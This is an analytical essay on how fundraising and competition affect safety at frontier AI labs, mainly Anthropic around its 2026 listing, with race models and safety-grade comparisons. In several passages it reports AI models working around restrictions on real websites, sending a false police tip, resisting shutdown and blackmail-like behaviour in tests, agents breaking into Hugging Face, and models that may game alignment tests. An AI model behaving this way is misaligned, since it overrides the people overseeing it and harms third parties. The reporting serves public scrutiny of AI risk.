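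By the end of November Anthropic had gone a little further alone. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published 11 days after the listing, its chief executive again rejected a pause but proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic would meanwhile try a voluntary limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.)

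The 14-day limit costs Anthropic little, because the company can still sell the model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the limit inadequate and imagines that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

The pretraining delay could cost much more. If it makes the next model six weeks late, and investors penalise only the lost time, it would cut a $1.5 trillion company's value by about $31 billion. The cost will be lower if Anthropic makes up some of the time later, and it can use the chips for other work while it waits.

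Outside shareholders who dislike such decisions can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. According to the cover pages of the prospectus, a company the founders control has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. If share-price pressure changes Anthropic's safety policy, it will probably be by changing what the founders think the company can afford.

### Judging the evidence in a Risk Report

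Because Anthropic replaced its automatic rule with Risk Reports, much depends on whether the reports would reveal a serious danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. According to a security commentator's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and changed its past assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result.

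METR's reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

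Investors are funding Anthropic to make its models more capable. If the models are low-risk mostly because they can't yet do enough damage, each improvement in capability makes them less safe unless the safeguards improve too.

The October review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

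METR had more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. By November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since February. In April, for instance, it clarified that doubling the rate of progress meant doubling the growth of AI's overall capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

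Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed the redactions. Keeping research methods from rivals is a reasonable aim and may slow the race, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

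A lab that is being careful also has trouble proving it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026. Cotra argues that auditors have little to verify so far, because companies don't make standard claims about risk that could be clearly confirmed or refuted. Alignment tests do not solve this, because it is hard to tell whether a model has become safer or has only learned to do well on the tests.

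## How investors have responded to caution and to safety failures

Executives who expect investors to punish caution may hurry even if investors would not punish it. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a rough test of how investors respond, because the company turned down revenue, held back a model, admitted to safety failures and warned buyers of catastrophe, and it sold shares after each of these.

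| Event | Revenue at stake | What Anthropic did | Next price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon dispute, February | A contract of about $200m, and possibly billions more | Kept its limits and sued | May round, at 2.4 times February's share price |
| Mythos Preview, April | No public estimate | Restricted access, then released a similar model with safeguards in June | The same May round |
| Unintended actions on real websites, October 9 | No public estimate | Published the incidents and cut internal tests off from the live internet | November listing, at 41% above May's price |
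| Risk warnings in the S-1, October 26 | None directly | Described the dangers over about 94 pages | The same listing |

The four events share two prices, so they amount to two observations rather than four.

### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted AI companies with defence contracts to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and surveillance of American citizens. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the dispute to at least early December 2025. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that on February 26, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede." President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department designated the company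 a supply-chain risk, which could also stop military suppliers from using Claude.

*Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) puts the contract at only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The designation threatened far more of it. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises what executives told a federal court in March. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and would make it more expensive to raise money. One partner had already replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. A financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 businesses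 had asked what dealing with Anthropic might mean for them. Anthropic had a reason to give high estimates, because it was asking a court to block the designation.

Investors disagreed about Anthropic's position. Of the six Mathews interviewed, Jacques Tohme of Amerocap opposed it, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost money. The biggest backers mostly kept quiet. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, although Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for silence, so keeping quiet didn't always mean disapproval.

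Investors privately pushed for a settlement. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that some contacted people they knew in the Trump administration, and some were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials. "It's an ego and diplomacy problem," one person said. But some investors thought Amodei could no longer give in without alienating employees and the customers who admired Anthropic's stand. None of these reports describes an investor threatening to withhold money.

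OpenAI signed its own classified deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, and said the deal contained the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it did, much of Anthropic's trouble came from its bad relations with the administration, and the episode is weaker evidence of how much safety limits hurt a lab.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion in the few weeks around the refusal, and had passed $47 billion by the May round. If Rao's "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, this growth reduced the threat from 16% of run-rate revenue in early March to 6% in May, before any court had ruled on it. The legal dispute was still open when the company listed. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in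 September, and Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking than earlier models that it shouldn't go on general sale. It gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Investors in the May round, between the two releases, paid 2.4 times February's price for a company that wasn't selling its best model to most customers.

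The restriction may have cost Anthropic very little, though. Its revenue more than doubled that quarter, and it was short of compute. Suppose, with invented prices, that a chip earns $6 an hour running existing models and would earn $8 running the restricted one. Holding back the new model then costs $2 an hour, because the chip is still in use. Investors also knew the model existed, so they could treat it as proof that Anthropic was ahead on hacking ability and expect to profit from it later.

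A longer or earlier pause would be a harder test of investors' patience. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes between withdrawing a finished model and stopping work on the next one. The essay is discussing the government's June 12 order, which took Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market, but the distinction also applies to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could keep developing better models throughout, so investors had to wait for some revenue but lost none of the progress they were funding.

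### Unintended actions weeks before the listing

On October 9, about six weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

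Institutional investors then ordered about $400 billion of stock, nearly five times the amount on sale to the public, according to Stanciuc. The shares sold above the price range Anthropic had advertised.

Both facts are less reassuring than they look. Institutions often ask for more shares than they want in a popular offering, expecting to receive only a fraction. Banks also sound out investors before choosing a price range. Anthropic's range came a month after the incident report, so it would already have included any discount for the incidents. Selling above the range shows only that demand exceeded the banks' latest expectations.

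Expectations were higher earlier in the year. In an interview with Morningstar, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes mentioned reports that Anthropic would aim for $2 trillion, a third more than it got. Slower revenue growth and a weak market for AI shares are the obvious explanations for the shortfall, but they could be masking a penalty for safety failures. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the disappointing third-quarter revenue figure lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. There seems to be no similar estimate for the October incidents, which did little harm to anyone and had no obvious effect on sales.

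### Extinction as a risk factor

The S-1's risk section takes up nearly a third of the filing and warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't control it properly. Direct Message News' *Anthropic’s prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) cites a passage about Anthropic's own models, which had tried to resist shutdown in tests and behaved in ways "resembling blackmail." According to Nolan, the filing also warns that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work.

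Some of the warnings concern the consequences of speaking about safety. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in visa decisions among what Anthropic fears from hostile politicians. The company told investors that it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

Buyers may have dismissed the warning about existential risk because it contained nothing new. Amodei had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions the risk only briefly and plays it down "quite a lot."

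Using a share price to measure fear of extinction has a more basic problem. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, regardless of who owns Anthropic's shares. Buying a supermarket's shares instead would not help, since the investor would be dead either way. An investor who cares only about money will therefore compare the two companies only in the 90% of cases where people survive. By contrast, a disaster that bankrupts Anthropic but not the supermarket does affect the choice.

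Investors can be rational and still ignore the worst outcomes. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing has little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

### What a rising price can hide

Anthropic's growth was so fast that investors could have punished it heavily without anyone noticing. The price rise that outsiders see combines two things:

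**observed rise = rise without a penalty × (1 − penalty)**

Anthropic's shares rose 2.4-fold between February and May. If investors had cut the price by 20% because of the Pentagon dispute, the shares would have risen threefold without it, and Anthropic's pre-money valuation would have been about $225 billion higher. The fall in Anthropic's revenue multiple over those months, from 27 to 21, doesn't show that investors applied a penalty, because OpenAI's multiple also fell during 2026 and multiples usually shrink as companies grow.

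Anthropic's investors are also unusual. Mathews notes that many early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good possible, and that the company has a strong base of investors in Europe, where people tend to be less sympathetic to the Pentagon. Anyone who disliked its views on safety could have invested in another lab. One of the six investors Mathews spoke to had recently sold, though Mathews doesn't say why. Investors drawn to a lab by promises of speed might respond much less favorably to the same decisions.

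Caution can also be part of what customers buy. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and Rolfes expects safety failures to lead to lawsuits, security costs and lost trust. The Pentagon dispute also brought in consumers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic had a record number of signups that Monday. An investor could welcome this as good marketing and still object to precautions that customers never see. Caution's appeal to customers also has limits, since the frightened companies in Rao's court case included the business customers on whom Anthropic's growth depends.

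### Scandals at xAI and OpenAI

xAI had no trouble raising money despite its carelessness, which suggests that investors weren't rewarding safety. In July 2025 its Grok chatbot praised Hitler in posts on X, and six months later investors put $20 billion into the company at a valuation of about $230 billion. The round coincided with the scandal over Grok's sexualised pictures of real people. SpaceX bought xAI the next month, so investors never set a separate price for xAI after the scandal.

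OpenAI had trouble raising money after a serious failure in July 2026, when its own agents broke into Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November, while the funding round was still open, over what Senator Bernie Sanders described as "knowingly building artificial intelligence models without safeguards." But investors had begun to balk before the lawsuit, and the complaints reported in the press were about the price, OpenAI's spending and its opaque accounts.

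These cases are consistent with investors who pay for growth and mostly ignore how a lab treats safety unless it affects growth. Such investors wouldn't object to caution itself, but they would penalize a lab for a long delay because it would reduce revenue. They would penalize a reckless lab only lightly as long as customers kept coming.

### Whether a public listing changes this

Before Anthropic listed, some observers expected its commitments to affect the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might want a discount because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. A week later, PitchBook gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and thought the S-1 could move it as low as 5.5 but no higher than 8.5.

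Critics of the listing expect the market and Anthropic's own staff to put pressure on the company. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the share price will react when a safety decision hurts profits, which gives investors a reason to push back. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, an average of about $44 million each, or roughly $17 million if that figure includes the founders' stakes. If a three-month delay lowered the share price by 4.5%, the low estimate given earlier, the average employee would lose between $0.8 million and $2 million on paper.

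Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects so much wealth to raise "temperature and egos." It could also make employees more independent, since an engineer with $17 million can afford to resign in protest or to stay and argue. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, which gave many of them some of that independence.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the mission by choosing four of the seven directors. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who has little hope for the Trust because the trustees have no authority over daily decisions. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper in which Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. According to NPR, the listed company has a different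 rule, under which ending the Trust requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Outsiders therefore can't abolish it alone, but Tallarita worries that founders and employees could do so together during a fight over whether to delay a model. The founders' majority of ordinary votes protects management from shareholders who disagree with it, whether management is cautious or impatient.

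Other critics doubt that there is much caution in the first place. The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a "competitive advantage." David Sacks, an investor who wants faster AI development, said the offering "must be paused" until someone had investigated the claims of an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September. Senator Elizabeth Warren was more concerned about savers and wanted closer scrutiny before the risks spread through public markets.

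When Anthropic opened trading on Nasdaq, Amodei said the listing had put the company "in a stronger financial position" and strengthened its resolve. He said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

Anthropic's reserves support the first part of this answer. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to model how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer obligations and pay. Anthropic has easily enough cash to cover such a delay. The effect on pay is harder to deal with, for the reason Tallarita gives.

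Directors of a public benefit corporation can cite its stated purpose to defend a costly delay against shareholders who argue that profit should have come first, but the legal form doesn't oblige them to delay any particular model. Sharma also found that outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must together hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's price, that stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Ordinary shareholders who invested because of the company's mission have to rely on the trustees, the company or the founders to enforce the agreement.

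Disclosure is probably the strongest argument for going public. Sharma could examine these rules because Anthropic had to file its charter and trust agreement, and Rolfes has told investors to look in the filings for serious safety incidents and details of testing. But securities law mainly requires companies to disclose what matters to shareholders, and Chakravorti's objection to the S-1 also applies to later reports.

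Daily trading also makes it possible to measure how investors react to a delay or an accident, at least roughly. An analyst can compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies:

**unexplained change = change in Anthropic's price − *k* × change in other AI shares**

Here *k* is the percentage by which Anthropic's shares usually move when other AI shares move by 1%. If *k* is 1.5 and other AI shares fall 4% on the day of an accident, Anthropic's should fall 6% anyway. If they fall 8%, the accident might explain the remaining 2 percentage points.

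The first opportunity to see how investors would respond to caution came 11 days after the listing, when Amodei announced the voluntary limit on using new models for research. Anthropic was also delaying its next round of pretraining, which might lower the company's value by about 2%, but its shares rose by about a third within a week. Investors evidently didn't panic, but bad news about OpenAI's revenue also came out that week, and a 2% drop would be very hard to detect in a rise that large.

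## Separating the effect of fundraising from the effect of competition

Even if Anthropic's shares had clearly fallen after Amodei announced the voluntary limit, nobody could have said exactly why investors sold. They might have disliked the lost revenue or expected a rival to use the time to get ahead. Similarly, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all raised money while competing with each other, so either fundraising or competition could explain a rushed safety test.

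More cases won't necessarily show whether fundraising or competition shortens safety testing. Suppose a lab normally gives its testers 15 days. Whenever a rival launches a strong model, the lab cuts this to 10 days and also starts a funding round to pay for a response. Rounds and short tests will always occur together, even if the executives never think about investors when they set release dates. To separate the two causes, we would need cases where a rival launched a strong model but the lab wasn't raising money, and the reverse. OpenAI's code red can't separate them, because Google had just overtaken OpenAI while OpenAI was preparing to raise money.

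### A race without investors

Competition can make developers careless even if nobody has to raise money. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

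**score = *c* − *s***

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

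If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team:

**leader's safety = lead / *e*, up to a maximum of 1**

For example, if the lead is 0.6 and enmity is 0.75, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but its chance of success would be below 20%, for an expected value of less than 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.25, for an expected value of 0.2. The second team therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety, and the leader doesn't have to go any faster.

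The next table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity between teams increases the danger, and so does more information, which surprised them. More teams also increase the danger, with an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

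The percentages are high because a *μ* of 1 means a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions. With two teams, full enmity and public capabilities, raising *μ* to 4 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 23%. None of these figures is an estimate for real labs.

The race model also assumes that precautions always slow developers down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar assumption and notes that many authors have argued for it. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should make AI companies invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It also argues that these companies neglect research on possible catastrophes. The race model therefore probably describes work on catastrophic risks better than work on everyday reliability.

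### Where money could enter the race

No team in the 2013 model can buy capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes capability as how fast a firm could develop AI without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. If a funding round raises capability, the round's effect on safety depends on who gets the money. In the next table, each lab that raises money gains 0.3 in capability. Enmity is 0.75 and the leader starts 0.6 ahead, as in the example.

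| Who raises money | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.6 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The leader | 0.9 | 1 | 0% |
| The second lab | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 20% |
| A new lab, which enters 0.3 behind the leader | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% |

A leading lab with more money can be more careful and still win, which supports the view that capital pays for safety. Money for a challenger makes the leader less careful, and if both receive equal sums, the two effects cancel out. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its money may have done little to change the gap between them.

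The effects of the lead and of extra teams follow directly from the model, but the idea that money buys capability is not part of it. The model doesn't specify how much capability a billion dollars buys, or whether investors prefer to back leaders or challengers.

Large rounds could also increase or decrease the number of competitors. Investors can create new labs by funding teams that have no revenue, but the cost of keeping up may force weaker labs to drop out or merge.

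Finance may also add to the effect of competition by changing enmity. An executive who cares only about money, and whose lab would go bankrupt if it lost the race, would get nothing from either a rival's success or a disaster, so enmity would be 1. In the example, raising enmity from 0.75 to 1 doubles the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. Large compute contracts could have this effect if they would bankrupt a lab that came second, though Anthropic has enough cash to survive a long period of weak growth.

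An investor with equal stakes in two labs would have an enmity close to 0 and would want both to be careful. But executives choose how long to test, and most of their wealth is usually in one lab.

### Models with income and impatience

Competitors in later models can earn money before the race ends. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and safe teams pay an extra cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams split a fixed market income each round in proportion to their speed. If someone exposes a team for ignoring safety, customers reject its products and it earns nothing.

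Suppose the market is worth 12 in each round, precautions cost 1, and an unsafe team is twice as fast. Two safe teams each earn 6 and keep 5. If one cuts corners, it earns 8 unless someone exposes it. Ignoring the prize at the end and the risk of disaster, cutting corners pays if the chance of exposure is below 37.5%. A lab that needed the income to stay in business would have more reason to take the risk, but the teams in this model can't run out of money.

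More funding lets a lab buy more compute, much as a lower price would. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only if performance improves faster than safety as spending grows. By the same logic, plentiful capital is dangerous if an extra dollar improves performance more than safety, and helpful if the opposite is true.

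*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and each firm chooses how fast to advance. In one pattern of behaviour, the follower always races, while the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what is safe, then pauses until safety knowledge or the follower catches up. A funding round for the follower could shorten this pause. If the follower needs nine months to catch up, the leader can pause for at most nine months. Funding that doubled the follower's speed would reduce that maximum to four and a half months.

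Firms in this model find it harder to slow down together when they can hide their capabilities, so information has a different effect than in the 2013 model. It is therefore unclear whether the disclosures a listed lab must make would increase or reduce racing. Labs can already learn a lot by using each other's products.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure why labs race. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

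Gan attributes the gap in risk to two forces: each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and each can win more of a commercial prize by arriving early. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap, but that share depends on which force one removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

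These figures come from a scenario in which Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then set the strength of the contest high enough to make the labs choose that share. The model therefore attributes to the contest any speed that its other forces can't explain, which would include any effect of real investor pressure.

The model can give a rough idea of how large that pressure might be. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points. (Hazard is roughly the same as the probability of catastrophe when both are small.) The labs refuse this delay because:

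**benefit refused = number of labs × (monthly discount rate + monthly gain from beating rivals)**

The number of labs appears because each of the three counts only a third of the danger. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year, so the gain from beating rivals has to be about 2.5% a month to produce the 8.3%. But investors in a frontier lab might want 20% a year, which is about 1.5% a month. If the labs used that discount rate, the gain from beating rivals would need to be only about 1.25% a month, half as much. The discount rate, multiplied by the number of labs, would then explain more than half of the 8.3%.

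This calculation, which Gan doesn't make, probably exaggerates the effect of investors. Investors want a 20% return partly because a lab might fail, and the model already includes some of that risk. The labs' executives may also be more patient than their shareholders. Still, someone who assumes that labs are patient will blame competition for speed that might come from the cost of capital.

Gan also finds that each lab has more reason to race as the number of labs grows, and that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them. In September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

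None of these models includes a lab that must persuade investors to fund its next round. A model that did would need to let investors judge the lab by its latest release and refuse to fund it if they were disappointed. The lab might then rush even without a rival, or it might raise enough in advance to ignore investors for several years.

### Comparing labs by source of money

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but are funded by their parent companies' profits. If labs hurry mainly because of their own fundraising, Google and Meta should be noticeably more careful.

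The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) don't separate the effect of fundraising from the effect of competition. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The next table leaves out two of those companies, and its last column shows the July grade for risk assessment, which covers testing before release.

| Lab | Source of money | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment |
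| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Funding rounds | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Funding rounds | C+ | C | C+ |
| xAI | Funding rounds, then SpaceX | D | F | D- |
| Google DeepMind | Parent's profits | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | Parent's profits | D | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent's profits | D- | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | Founder's fund, then outside investors | D | F | F |

On a scale where a C is worth 2.0, the three labs with a history of large rounds averaged 1.86 in July, and the three with rich parent companies averaged 1.40. The difference could easily be due to chance. There are 20 ways to divide these six labs into two groups of three, and in six of them the first group leads by at least as much. Even if every lab in the first group had scored higher than every lab in the second, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

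The labs also differ in many ways besides funding. xAI, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, and they received the three lowest overall grades in the table. The index partly rewards openness, so not answering may have lowered their grades. Anthropic and xAI have both raised billions, but Anthropic's founders cared about safety from the start, while xAI's founder, Musk, doesn't believe in separate safety departments.

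Changes over time are more informative. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited what competitors might do. Google and Meta didn't need to please investors in a funding round, so their changes are good evidence that competition alone can weaken a safety promise. Similarly, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety document.

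OpenAI also worried about racing before its large funding rounds. In its Charter, published in 2018 when it was still a nonprofit funded by donations, OpenAI expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions," as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

But Google and Meta don't show what would happen without investors, because Alphabet's and Meta's shares trade every day and their shareholders also want a return on AI spending. Fundraising at other labs can affect them too. If OpenAI uses a $40 billion round to develop models faster, Google may speed up in response. Both labs would then test less because of the round, and comparing them would show no difference. The comparison can help to show whether a lab hurries because of its own fundraising, but it can't show whether fundraising has sped up the whole industry.

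A lack of regulation could explain haste in both groups. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed it for the poor grades in an interview with Fortune (2025). A legally required testing period would apply to both Google and OpenAI, so neither could get ahead by skipping it. Without such rules, fundraising and competition could each push labs to rush, so the lack of regulation doesn't help separate their effects.

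Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the lab that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has investors but hasn't depended on customers. In July 2026, it had no product, no revenue and a $32 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI has raised $7 billion in total. Some investors are therefore willing to fund a lab with no revenue if they believe in its research.

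Safe Superintelligence claims that its business model protects safety work from short-term commercial pressure. This is plausible for release dates, because the company had no customers waiting for a model. But it also plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so it wants to move quickly even without a product. The institute didn't grade the company, and without a released model nobody can compare its testing with other labs'.

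The company's protection from commercial pressure may not last. Nvidia's investment is meant to let it increase its compute tenfold within a year, and a larger compute bill would give it more reason to seek revenue or another funding round. Globes reported in August that a first product might be near.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek used to be the best example of a strong lab without outside investors, because its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for it. DeepSeek got a D for safety in December 2025, the same grade as Meta and xAI, so having no outside investors hadn't made it unusually careful.

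DeepSeek has since raised money from outside investors. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* reports that its second outside round raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion), with 42% coming from technology companies and 27% from state-owned investors. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the company's valuation at about $92 billion and reports growing interest in whether it can deliver commercial results to match.

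DeepSeek could become a useful before-and-after comparison. If it began releasing models faster and testing them less after the round, while similar Chinese labs did not, investors would be a likely cause. Its safety grade won't help much with this comparison, because the grade had already fallen to an F on evidence gathered before the second round. DeepSeek also has no published safety framework that outsiders could check for weakening.

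### Evidence from other industries

There are so few frontier labs to compare that studies of other industries can help, because they cover many more companies and count accidents directly. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the relationship was strongest among smaller carriers. But low profits may not have caused the accidents, since bad management could have led to both.

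Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw addressed this problem more directly in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They studied injury records from individual American workplaces and used several methods, such as examining changes in cash flow, to isolate the effect of a company's finances. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt, and they rose after cash flow fell unexpectedly and dropped after it got a boost. Higher injury rates also went with substantially lower company value, so shareholders did not simply benefit when a company spent less on safety.

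Both studies concern companies short of cash, whereas frontier labs that have just raised billions have plenty. The studies therefore suggest that a successful round should help safety, because executives no longer have to choose between spending on safety and paying immediate bills. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for its safety work many times over, so the studies give little reason to expect cuts there.

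These findings are more relevant to a lab whose fundraising has failed. OpenAI still has about $130 billion, but if it kept losing money and investors refused to provide more, it might pay for compute by cutting work that protects its long-term value. The finding about smaller airlines suggests that safety at labs with less cash deserves particular attention.

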